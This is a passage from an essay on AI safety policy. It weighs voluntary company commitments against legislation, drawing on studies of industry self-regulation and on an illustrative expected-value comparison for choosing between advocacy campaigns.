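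Older industries provide better evidence. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that companies cut toxic chemical releases more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They interpreted this as an attempt to avoid stricter laws. In the same year Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry set up after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. They found that members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme, and pointed to its lack of penalties as an explanation. Together the studies suggest that the threat of stricter laws can lead companies to change voluntarily, but that a signed promise may achieve little once the threat has gone.

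The account by Maxwell and his colleagues also poses a problem for advocates, because in it companies restrain themselves to prevent a law. The accord could work the same way. David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". If undecided members of Congress accept Sacks's view, the accord will make a statute less likely. Advocates can limit this by publishing what each company promised and reporting in January which promises it kept. A missed deadline would be a good argument for turning the accord into law.

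A rough comparison shows how the threat of legislation could affect someone's choice of where to work. In the earlier example, a legislative campaign on a short timeline raised the chance of a timely law by 0.5 percentage points, and the law cut the risk of catastrophe by four points, for an expected reduction of 0.0002. Suppose a campaign aimed at companies has a 5% chance of winning a commitment that cuts the risk by one point, but half of such commitments don't last until they are needed. Its expected reduction is 0.00025, slightly more than the legislative campaign's. If the legislative campaign also raises the chance of the same commitment by two points, because companies fear the bill, its expected reduction rises by 0.0001 to 0.0003, making it the better choice.

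The figures are invented and the margin is small, so a person's skills and contacts should usually decide between the two on a short timeline. If no law could arrive in time, the legislative campaign would be worth only the 0.0001 that comes from the threat, and the company campaign would be clearly better. On a medium timeline, the gap is much wider and favors legislation. If only one commitment in ten lasts until it is needed, and it then cuts the risk by half a point, the company campaign is worth 0.000025, while the law alone is worth 16 times as much.

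The two campaigns also affect each other. If everyone who expects short AI timelines stopped lobbying legislators and tried to persuade companies instead, executives would have less reason to listen to them.
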